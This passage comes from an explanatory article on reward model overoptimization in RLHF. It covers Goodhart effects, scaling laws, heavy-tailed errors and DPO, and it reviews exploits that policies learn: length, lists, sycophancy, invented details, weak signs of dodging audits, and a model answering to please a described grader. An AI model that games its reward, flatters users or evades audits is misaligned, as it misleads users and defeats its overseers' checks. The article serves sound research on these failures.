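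No simple formula fitted the proxy reward well enough to predict it, but it rose roughly in a straight line with d. The gap between the two rewards therefore grows from the beginning of optimization, long before the gold reward starts to fall.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks. In best-of-n, a and b both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, the same a worked for every size, so the whole benefit of a larger reward model came from a smaller b, which means it helped mainly by staying useful for longer.

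More comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though a and b followed no clean trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the data did not help. The average validation loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, compared with 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons. With human labels, Stiennon and colleagues had found that each doubling of the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

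Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would hold up equally well under optimization, however they reached that loss. Their data only weakly supported this. All the proxies also shared one architecture, one source of labels and one source of responses, so the results are little evidence about reward models from different developers, which can produce very different policies even when their accuracy is similar.

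Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. The researchers tested only these two sizes, so they could easily have missed a trend.

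Adding a KL penalty increased the proxy reward the policy earned at a given KL divergence, but not the gold reward. The penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, which had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and the researchers could not explain why.

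KL divergence from the initial policy grows at very different rates under best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO builds each step on the last, and without a penalty its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that growth comes from changes unrelated to reward, such as a drift toward different but equally good wording. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead of KL. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n, but its gold reward peaked higher.

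### Selection picks up errors along with quality

Part of the gap would appear even if the reward model had no systematic errors. When two responses are equally good and the reward model overrates one of them, selecting the response with the higher reward picks the overrated one. As the number of competing responses grows, the winner's reward tends to be inflated by a larger error.

Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise with an average of zero, and both follow bell curves. Gao and colleagues give the average quality of the responses that receive a particular score:

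average quality = μ + (score − μ) · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

Here μ is the average quality of all responses and Var is the variance. The fraction is the share of any gain in score that comes from higher quality. It is 50% when quality and noise have equal variance, and 80% when the noise has a quarter of the variance of the quality.

If true quality and noise each have a variance of 1, best-of-16 raises the score by 2.5 on average and true quality by 1.25. Best-of-1,000 raises the score by 4.6 and true quality by 2.3. The gap nearly doubles but quality keeps rising, so this kind of noise explains disappointing gains but not the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. They conclude that either the noise follows a different distribution or there is another kind of error.

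The favored explanation for the growing gap is that the policy starts producing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, for example, the reward model may learn to score length itself. Its scores are then accurate for answers of ordinary length but misleading for answers longer than any in its training data.

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways Goodhart's law can arise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarizes their taxonomy and gives the basketball example in the table. Gao and colleagues applied the taxonomy to reward models.

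| Goodhart effect | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score contains noise, so selection partly selects noise | Choosing basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | Optimization leaves the range where score and quality went together | Answers grow past the length at which more detail helps |
| Causal | The score follows something that accompanies quality without producing it | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding adds no information |
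| Adversarial | The policy actively manipulates the score | A capable policy works out how to deceive the reward model |

Gao and colleagues link regressional effects to the formulas' coefficient a, which is smaller than the slope of the proxy reward. They link extremal effects to b, which bends the gold curve down. If they are right, larger reward models have a smaller b because they stay accurate further from their training data. This interpretation fits the curves, but no experiment tested it separately. Gao and colleagues did not think their models were capable of adversarial strategies, and they warned that the formulas might fail for models that are.

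### Rare, very large errors

Noise can also reverse a gain when very large errors are common enough. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score equals true quality for 999 responses out of 1,000. The remaining response gets a huge bonus unrelated to its quality, and the bonuses vary so much in size that the response with the largest one wins. This reward model orders 99.9% of pairs correctly, but best-of-n gives the following results.

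| Samples | Chance that at least one has a bonus | Average gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

With 10,000 samples, selecting by this reward is no better than picking a response at random. The reward model's errors are unrelated to quality, and its accuracy does not fall as the number of samples grows. Selection gets worse only because rare errors have more chances to appear.

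In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out how the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer, affects whether the measure still tracks the goal among the highest-scoring options. They assume that the error is independent of the goal.

If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the highest scores falls toward zero extremely slowly. If the goal is bounded and the error follows an exponential distribution, that correlation reaches exactly zero. An exponential tail has the same shape wherever one cuts it, so above a certain score, further increases in the score are unrelated to the goal. Further optimization is then useless but harmless, which the researchers call a weak Goodhart's law. If very large errors are even more common, as in a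 power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation can turn negative. Further optimization then does harm, which they call a strong Goodhart's law.

As a rough guide for errors with thick tails, they advise selecting at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal. At a correlation of 0.9, that is at least the top 49%. Selecting only the top 1%, about as strict as best-of-100, would require a correlation of 0.99995. No reward model fitted to human preferences comes near that, so even ordinary best-of-n would be risky if reward-model errors had such tails.

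A KL penalty discourages a policy from making very rare responses common, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it may not stop the gap between reward and true quality from growing. If rewards under the initial policy are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the initial policy stays arbitrarily close to zero.

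The proof moves a small probability, c/t, onto responses whose reward is above t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, at a cost of roughly

KL ≈ (c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(reward > t)]

Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, and the goal is to raise the policy's average reward by 10. Giving 1% of the policy's probability to responses with rewards above 1,000 requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Giving 0.001% to responses with rewards above a million requires only 0.0003 nats. If rewards instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the first option would require about 5,000 nats, and higher reward thresholds would require even more.

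If the extreme rewards come from errors, such a policy earns enormous reward but is almost identical to the initial one and no more useful. The theorem shows that these policies exist but does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both reward and KL. However, they also proved that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the quality of the ideal policy without limit.

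One test for heavy tails used two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The rewards mostly followed an approximate bell curve, although it was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens had heavy tails.

They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from that model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The evidence so far is against this kind of failure in ordinary reward models, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards only suggest light-tailed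 errors.

### Errors that depend on quality

If errors are light-tailed, the decline in Gao's experiments must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality, so the responses with the most inflated scores tend to be worse than average. They acknowledge that Gao's reward models, unlike the open models, might have had heavy-tailed errors.

They give a simple example in which the error depends on quality. True quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but adds noise with a variance of 4 to responses within one standard deviation of the average. The noise averages zero at every level of quality and has no heavy tail. Yet more than 99% of scores above 4 belong to mediocre responses, because excellent responses are far rarer than mediocre ones with large positive noise. As selection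 becomes stricter, the average quality of the selected responses returns to zero.

Real reward models could easily have errors of this kind, because they have to score unfamiliar responses from superficial features. No one has measured how error and quality depend on each other across the whole range of a policy's responses. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the theory to cases where error and quality are not independent, which are probably the cases that matter for reward models.

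### Why a small average error is no guarantee

A small average error on the training data does not guarantee that a reward model will avoid these problems, because optimization changes which responses the language model produces.

Regret is the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy available to it. The ideal KL-penalized policy, which multiplies each response's initial probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales, shows how large regret can be. Suppose one response in a million has a flaw that makes the reward model overrate it by 1 point, while every other response gets the same, correct reward. The average error under the initial policy is one millionth of a point. At β = 0.05, the value that Stiennon and colleagues used for their final large model, the flawed response's probability grows by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, relative to the others. The policy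 then gives the flawed response more than 99.7% of the time.

This policy has moved about 13.8 nats, almost the same distance as Stiennon's final model. The penalty for moving that far is 0.69 points, less than the 1 point the policy gains from the error. More generally, an overrated response begins to dominate once the error exceeds β · log(1/p), where p is its initial probability. If the flaw occurs in one response in a million, even 100,000 comparisons will probably not include an example.

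The ideal policy is an extreme case. A policy-gradient method learns only from the scores of responses it samples, so a policy that would need a million samples to find a flaw in the reward model may never find it. But in a real network, raising the probability of one kind of response also raises the probability of similar ones, so training can approach a rare flaw through milder versions of it.

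The choice of comparisons can also leave a gap that more data of the same kind will not close. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, construct a case in which one pair of responses is compared only once and every other label goes to a different pair. If that single label is wrong, the standard maximum-likelihood fit leads the policy to choose a bad response. The expected loss under maximum likelihood stays above 0.1 as labels are added, while the error of a pessimistic method that allows for the uncertainty shrinks toward zero.

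### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct preference optimization (DPO) overoptimizes in much the same way as methods that use a separate reward model, even though it has no such model to exploit.

DPO starts from the same ideal policy. Solving that formula for the reward gives

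r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss turns the policy itself into a reward model:

L = −log σ(β · log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)])

Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one, with both measured against the initial policy. A smaller β allows the policy to move further from the initial policy.

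Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data. They used seven values of β and three loss functions: DPO, IPO and SLiC. IPO aims for a fixed margin between the two responses, while SLiC stops widening the margin once it is large enough. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset, and the researchers used the models' win rates in place of gold reward.

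For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the initial model. Weakly constrained policies often peaked after a quarter of the training data, then got worse as their KL divergence kept growing. The smallest model moved furthest and declined almost immediately. The largest was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no decline.

Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in d, the form of Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore confirm that the curve rises and then falls, but they don't distinguish between the two formulas.

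For DPO and SLiC, the ranking accuracy of the policy's implied reward on preference pairs was almost unrelated to the win rate. For IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both. Ranking accuracy therefore predicts quality no better with these methods than it does with separate reward models.

But the cause of the decline may be different. Unlike ordinary RLHF, standard DPO generates no new responses during training for a reward model to misjudge, and its loss contains no term for responses outside the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the dataset contains one label preferring A to B and another preferring B to A. If the initial policy gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also does. A policy that gives A and B 50% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1%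 each and C 98%, although no label mentions C.

Rafailov and colleagues saw this happen in a toy problem with a small recurrent network and a single preference pair. With all three methods, the network moved a substantial share of its probability to sequences not in the data, while the probability of both sequences in the pair fell. In a large language model, earlier training will influence where that probability goes, so the toy result shows how the failure can arise but not how often it does.

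### Later tests with other judges

Gao's formulas, peaks and comparisons of model size all depend on one gold reward model. That model belonged to the same GPT-3 family as the proxies, so they may have shared mistakes that human labelers would have noticed. The researchers saw similar-looking curves in a second setting, question answering with web search, but did not test the formulas against human judgments. The setup also leaves out any difference between what labelers choose and what people want.

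In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and focused on the number of comparisons, for which Gao's trends were unclear. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, built on Qwen3, had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the dataset size from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples.

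The peak rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57% for a straight line. The square-root form had a clearer advantage over the plain logarithm for the larger proxies. The pattern remained when the researchers added realistic noise that changed about a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the ideal KL-penalized policy.

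Their theory explains the shape with a limit on the gain in quality:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The part with K limits how much a policy can gain by moving K nats, even with perfect knowledge. It gives the same linear rise in d as the start of Gao's best-of-n curve. The part with M applies because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and, in this model, give no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best response among those compared.

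Moving further than about log(pM) nats therefore adds risk without further benefit. Doubling the data extends this distance by only about 0.7 nats. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by about 37%. The theory treats the quality of each response as independent, whereas real reward models generalize from one response to similar ones, so these numbers are a guide to the shape of the curve, not to where a particular training run should stop. The experiments involved no human labels or policy training.

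Gold reward also does not always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a testbed with three model families in which gold reward leveled off while the proxy reward continued to rise.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, returned to human judgments. They used existing collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. In most tests, one rater's scores served as the proxy and the average of the other raters' scores as the measure of quality. In another, GPT-4o's scores were the proxy. The researchers gave more weight to items with high proxy scores, as the ideal KL-penalized policy would, and calculated how the human ratings changed. For small shifts, they derived

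gain in human rating ≈ A · √KL + B · KL

This has the same form as Gao's best-of-n formula, with A in place of a and B in place of −b. But here both coefficients can be calculated before any optimization:

A = √2 · average of (J · Z)

B = average of (J · Z²) − ⅔ · average of (J · Z) · average of Z³

J is an item's human rating minus the average rating, and Z is its proxy score in standard deviations from the average score. A is large when items with high proxy scores also have high human ratings. The first part of B is negative when items with unusual proxy scores, high or low, have below-average ratings. The second part corrects for a lopsided distribution of proxy scores. If the score is quality plus independent noise and both follow bell curves, B is zero and plotting the gain against √KL gives a straight line. A bend in that line is therefore evidence of something beyond simple noise.

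Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gains on the rest. Predictions using both coefficients were more accurate than those using only A or only the reliability of the ratings. In a small experiment with DPO training, with a reward model scoring in place of people, the policy achieved about half the gain that ideal reweighting would give at the same KL divergence.

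The human ratings cover only shifts of up to 0.10 nats. Best-of-2 sampling moves a policy by 0.19 nats, and quality in Gao's experiments peaks at several nats or more. The ratings therefore support only the early part of the curve. Direct human evidence that quality later falls comes mainly from the summaries that Stiennon's labelers judged in 2020.

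## What policies learn to do to win reward

When proxy reward rises faster than true quality, the difference comes from identifiable response features, such as length, lists or a confident tone. Most of these features start out as rough signs of quality. Labelers choose responses with them slightly more often, the reward model learns to score the features themselves, and training then makes them far more common than the labelers' choices justify.

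*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 preference pairs from the training data of several open reward models. When only one response in a pair had a list or similar structure, labelers preferred it 65.5% of the time. If nothing else differed, a Bradley-Terry model would give lists a reward bonus of log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. Suppose the initial policy uses lists in 10% of its responses. At β = 0.05, the ideal KL-penalized policy multiplies the odds of a list by e^(0.64/0.05), or about 360,000, so more than 99.99% of its responses contain one, even though labelers favored lists only about two times out of three. Real training stops well short of the ideal policy but moves in the same direction.

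The researchers also tested the reward models directly by having a language model rewrite responses to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest much the same. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. The reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time. People mostly preferred it too, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs. The training labels barely favored jargon (54.4%), yet the models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. Averaged over five features, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's.

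### Length

Earlier researchers had noticed that responses grew longer after RLHF, but mostly treated this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked response length from the preference labels to the final policy on three datasets, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | People | Upvotes | Generated by a language model |
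| Pairs in which the longer response is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and learned reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting policy, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting policy, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

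To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers grouped responses by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, a set of long-form answers to questions, almost none of the reward gain remained. The Stack Exchange answers were already close to the length limit before training, which left less room to gain reward by writing more.

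The researchers then replaced the learned reward with 1 − |length/target − 1|, which is highest when a response hits a target length. This reward doesn't depend on content, but it produced nearly the same win rates. The judges were language models standing in for people, and they may have favored longer text. Length alone can't explain the result. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting policy won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although those responses were longer than the ones from length-only training. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

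Length dominated the reward scores partly because the reward models learned little else. For most training pairs, the gap between the two scores stayed near zero through several epochs. In most pairs with large gaps, the longer response was better, and when a reward model gave the worse response a much higher score, that response was usually the longer one. Balancing the training pairs by length nearly removed the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT and Stack Exchange, but on RLCD it fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

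### Lists and bold text

A policy can add formatting far more easily than it can improve its content. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured the effect of formatting alone on reward. They took responses with a given formatting pattern, removed the pattern, and had reward models and language-model judges choose between the two versions. An unbiased judge would choose each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, and ArmoRM did so 98% of the time. ArmoRM was the gold reward in the main experiments by Razin's and Shang's teams, so some of the gains they measured could reflect formatting.

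A few biased labels are enough to produce such a preference. After Zhang and colleagues removed every training pair that contained bold text or lists, the resulting reward model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding pairs in which only the preferred response had a list, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised that figure to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favoring bold text raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

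Policies also learned the bias. The researchers trained a Llama 3 model with DPO on its own responses, ranked by one of four reward models. Bold text and lists became more common with all four, including the one whose training data contained neither. GPT-4 tended to prefer responses with emojis and links, but human labelers did not, so a reward model trained on GPT-4's labels can learn to reward features that no person favored.

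### Agreement with the user

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found related behavior in all five assistants it tested. For example, when a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

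To look for a cause in the human preference labels, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful, was assertive or agreed with the user. A regression on these features predicted the human choices with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also raised the chance of winning.

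The reward model behind Claude 2 had a similar mix of preferences. In each test prompt, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and the reward model scored two answers, a persuasive one that agreed with the user and one that corrected the error. It scored the agreeable answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because each agreeable answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

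Optimizing for reward had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n with the Claude 2 reward model made answers less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, the policy repeated users' mistakes more often and gave feedback that depended more on whether the user liked the text. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages to narrow down where sycophancy enters during training. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the pretrained models but present in every model with further training. That training begins with supervised fine-tuning, so the reward model can't be the only cause.

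### A controlled test of unearned reward

Length, formatting and agreement can all be useful, so it is hard to say how much of a policy's reward is unearned. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues built an experiment to measure this. They gave models of 1 to 2 billion parameters from three families, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, the same supervised fine-tuning, then had each family's policy write two responses to each of 20,000 prompts. They labeled the pairs with a gold reward and trained all the proxy reward models on pairs from this shared pool.

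The gold reward was the average of two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, each with 8 billion parameters, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. The two agreed on 91.4% of test pairs, and judges from another model family, Gemma 4, agreed with their average on about 86%. The gold reward did not favor longer responses, since the shorter response won 55.6% of the training and test pairs.

When trained on equal data, the Qwen proxy was clearly the most accurate. The researchers therefore trained it on only 3,000 pairs, so that its accuracy matched the Llama proxy's, at 79.8%. They then used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen policy and a Llama policy against each proxy for 600 steps, with three runs per combination. They used OLMo only in best-of-n.

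The team put proxy and gold rewards on a common scale, in standard deviations, and borrowed the economic term "rent" for the difference between them. Their capture index is the share of the gain in proxy reward that gold reward does not match:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward)

If training raises proxy reward by 3.0 and gold reward by 1.8, the index is 1 − 1.8/3.0, or 0.4. An index of 0 means that gold reward rose as much as proxy reward, and an index above 1 means that gold reward fell.

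| Policy | Proxy | Capture index | Final length (tokens) | Rent associated with length | Rent removed by rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 420 | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 847 | 30% | 6% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 308 | 14% | 12% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 553 | 22% | 9% |

By the end, 41% to 66% of the proxy gain had no matching gain in gold reward. In one run the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, while gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. In the main runs, gold reward fell at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty with limiting the drop, and gold reward did decline in a single run with a weaker penalty.

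Noise alone would produce some of this rent. The two proxies correlated with gold reward at about 0.71, which would give a capture index of 0.29 if both scores followed bell curves. The Llama policies had capture indices well above that. The researchers think the weaker Llama model had less real quality to gain.

To find out which behaviors earned the extra reward, the team used eight automatic rewrites, each of which removed one behavior and left the rest of the text unchanged, and then scored the responses again. Removing formatting eliminated 35% of the rent for the Qwen policy with the Qwen proxy. With the Llama proxy, it eliminated at most 4%, and lists of outside resources mattered slightly more than formatting. Best-of-n with the same reward models showed no rent from formatting, so the policies had learned this behavior during reinforcement learning.

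The starting policies wrote about 220 tokens per response, and every trained policy wrote more. The estimates for length are correlational and overlap with those for formatting. Together, length and the rewrites account for at most about half of the rent.

The share of responses with formatting also rose in three open model series with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It increased by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference optimization, then stayed flat in the next stage, which used programs instead of a reward model to check the answers.

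### Invented details and avoided questions

To look for habits that simple rewriting can't remove, Wang and colleagues asked the policies 300 factual questions and 300 questions about things that don't exist, such as the provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014." An honest answer to a question of the second kind is that the policy can't verify the item.

| Policy | Proxy | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
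|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The two proxies were equally accurate but led to opposite behavior. Policies trained with the Qwen proxy answered almost everything and invented details in 97% to 100% of the probes. Those trained with the Llama proxy left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Correct answers became rarer in all four cases.

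The starting policies already invented details most of the time, so the Qwen proxy mostly strengthened an existing tendency. On the starting policies' responses, it scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above admissions of uncertainty, while the gold reward scored them at least 0.80 below. The Llama proxy's effect is harder to explain. Before training, it gave the Qwen policy's invented details no bonus but gave the Llama policy's a bonus of about 0.56, yet the Llama policy largely stopped inventing details. Comparing invented details only with admissions of uncertainty did not predict that the policy would shift to a third kind of answer, advice on where to look.

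Sycophancy hardly changed, with policies adopting wrong answers that users suggested about as often after training as before. These responses received about the same reward from the proxies as others did, although their gold rewards were 0.40 to 1.43 lower. The researchers conclude that errors that don't affect a proxy's reward persist, while errors that raise it become more common. This fits the mixed results of Sharma and colleagues, in which agreement was only one of several features the reward model rewarded.

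All the reinforcement learning used just two proxy reward models, one Qwen and one Llama, so the contrast may reflect those two models more than their families in general. The labels came from other reward models rather than people, so the experiment does not show which errors human labels would encourage.

### A shared model family adds a fixed bonus

A reward model might be easier to exploit when it shares the policy's pretraining, because the two could have the same blind spots. Wang and colleagues tested this with best-of-n across all nine combinations of policy and proxy family. Proxies rated responses from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher, relative to gold reward, than proxies from other families did. This bonus was present at n = 1 and barely changed as n rose to 256.

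Reinforcement learning gave much the same result. At a KL divergence of 4 nats, the capture index differed by 0.002 between same-family and cross-family pairs, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.10. A fixed bonus biases a reward model's comparisons between different language models, but it gives a policy no additional way to raise its score.

The amount of training data mattered far more than shared pretraining. With best-of-64, the average capture index fell from 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs to 0.17 for those trained on 80,000. Every proxy had trained on responses from all three families, which may be why shared pretraining made little difference. Malik's team, by contrast, got weaker PPO results from reward models of another lineage.

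### Frequent mild audits

In the same experiment, the researchers tried to curb rent with audits, meaning occasional checks with the gold reward during training. They audited each response with probability p. Without an audit, the response received its proxy reward. With one, it received

gold reward − F · max(0, rent − tolerance)

where F sets the size of the fine. Suppose a response has a proxy reward of 3 and a gold reward of 1, and the tolerance is 1. Its rent is 2, which exceeds the tolerance by 1. Without an audit it earns 3. With an audit it earns −4 if F is 5, and −49 if F is 50. Auditing 20% of responses at F = 5 and 2% at F = 50 gives the same expected fine, and a simple economic model of deterrence predicts the same effect.

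The table shows how often the Gemma judges preferred the Qwen policy's responses after training with the Qwen proxy over its responses before that training.

| Audits | Share of responses audited | F | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% |
| Rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| Frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
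| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% |
| Gold reward for every response | 100% | 0 | 75.7% |

With the expected fine held constant, the win rate rose 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare audits with large fines halved the capture index, but the judges found the responses barely better. One likely reason is that a few very large fines dominate the training updates and make them erratic.

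More frequent audits also put more gold reward into training, which could raise quality even if the fines deter nothing. The run without fines suggests this effect is small at an audit rate of 5%, but there was no such run at 20%. Most of the improvement came between 2% and 5%, so the case for auditing much more often than 5% is weak.

Targeted audits checked responses that the Qwen proxy scored far higher than the Llama proxy did. Per audit, they raised the win rate about as much as random audits. The researchers also looked for signs that the policy was learning to keep the gap between the two scores just below the threshold for an audit. Under targeted audits, 3.7% more responses fell just below the threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The interval for the difference includes zero, so this is only weak evidence that the policy learned to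 avoid audits. Two common remedies, a length penalty and taking the lower of two proxies' scores, gave lower win rates than using no audits.

### Habit or a model of the grader

A policy can learn any of these behaviors without representing its grader. It can drift toward lists or invented details without any information about where the reward comes from. When Wang and colleagues searched their policies' outputs for exploitative strategies, they found no text addressed to a grader. Even clustering below an audit threshold could arise this way, because fines make responses above the threshold less likely.

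More capable models may move from amplifying surface features to treating the evaluator as something to manipulate, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes. The difference matters because a habit of amplifying surface features persists when the grader changes, whereas a policy that tracks its grader may behave well only while it expects good behavior to earn reward.

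*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reward-seeking" for behavior that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a partly trained version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

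Such reasoning is an unreliable measure, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down, or recognize the test and give the answer it expects the testers to want. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of documents, including fake articles and company memos, that described what different parties prefer. One copy of the model trained on documents in which the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is then

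grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when users prefer them)

If the copies use comprehensions 90% and 30% of the time, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favor. The documents must give the grader and users opposite preferences, because if they mentioned only the grader, a helpful model might infer that users want comprehensions too. The documents also never showed an AI system following either preference, so the model could not copy the behavior from them.

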